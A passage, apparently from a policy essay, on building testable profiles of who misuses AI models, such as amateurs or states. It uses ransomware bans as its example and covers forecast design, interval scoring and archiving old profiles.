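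Suppose identity checks would prevent 80 per cent of the damage by amateurs but only 10 per cent of the damage by states, while early repairs would prevent 45 per cent of either. If the developer can choose only one, identity checks are better when amateurs would cause more than half of the damage, and repairs are better when they would cause less. A profile that put the amateurs' share between 70 and 90 per cent would therefore be precise enough to settle the choice. If the range were 30 to 70 per cent, the developer would need better evidence or a safeguard that works reasonably well whichever group causes more damage.

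A profile is worth the effort when a plausible change in the actor would change the decision. If software makers should get early access to a model regardless of whether gangs or states are the main danger, the developer can make that decision without a profile.

Open-weight models strengthen the case for profiles, because the developer has no accounts to verify and usually no requests to watch. The developer can measure the model's abilities before release, but the likely harm also depends on who can afford to run the model, who can remove its safeguards and who couldn't already do the same thing without it. Zhang's argument that developers should state which actor they have in mind is strongest for these models. Some evidence of behaviour emerges after release. Goldstein and Sastry suggest that investigators look at criminal forums and leaked chat logs, and that journalists interview the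 people involved. But this evidence is patchy, and by the time it emerges the developer can do little about the model.

### Making a profile testable

"Low-skilled criminals will increasingly use AI for ransomware" is nearly impossible to prove wrong. Martinuz and Ceravolo's test of EPSS suggests how to do better. They fixed the date on which each prediction counted, the flaws it covered, the event that would count as a success and the time allowed for it. They also kept later information out of the predictions. A developer could write a profile in the same way:

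| Part of the profile | Example |
|---|---|
| Who it covers | Users whom the developer bans for building ransomware |
| Dates | The forecast is final on December 15, 2026, and covers bans from January to June 2027 |
| Prediction | Between 55 and 75 per cent of these users will have no sign of earlier programming experience |
| Confidence | 80 per cent |
| Who judges | Two investigators who use a written definition and haven't seen the forecast |
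| Unclear cases | Reported separately, with the result calculated both with and without them |
| Comparison | A forecast based only on the share in the previous six months |

Over many forecasts of this kind, about 80 per cent of the ranges should contain the true figure. A forecaster could achieve that by making some ranges absurdly wide, so the interval score, a standard measure for ranges, also penalises width. For an 80 per cent range, the score is the width plus ten times the distance by which the true figure falls outside the range. Lower scores are better.

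If the true share were 72 per cent, the range of 55 to 75 would score 20. A cautious range of 10 to 90 would also contain the answer but would score 80. If the simple comparison had given a range of 50 to 70, it would score 40, with 20 for its width and 20 for missing by two points. The profile would then have predicted the share better than the previous six months' figures did, at least on this occasion.

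A forecast should be tested on more than one occasion and against more than a few cases. If the developer banned only ten such users, a single doubtful judgement could change the share by ten percentage points. The forecast should therefore include a minimum number of cases, below which the result counts as neither a success nor a failure. For rarer events, such as the first attack of a certain kind, the developer can state a probability and a deadline and calculate a Brier score, but it will need many such forecasts before the average score means much.

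The developer should also record when it releases a model, changes a safeguard or improves its detection, since any of these could alter who gets banned. Reporting results separately for the months before and after each change would help show its effect.

Publishing a detailed profile in advance could help attackers avoid fitting it. The developer could instead give a dated copy to an outside evaluator and publish it later with the results. The developer should also keep every old version. Martinuz and Ceravolo could test EPSS months later only because they had an archive of its daily scores, and a developer that quietly overwrites its old profiles makes such a test impossible.
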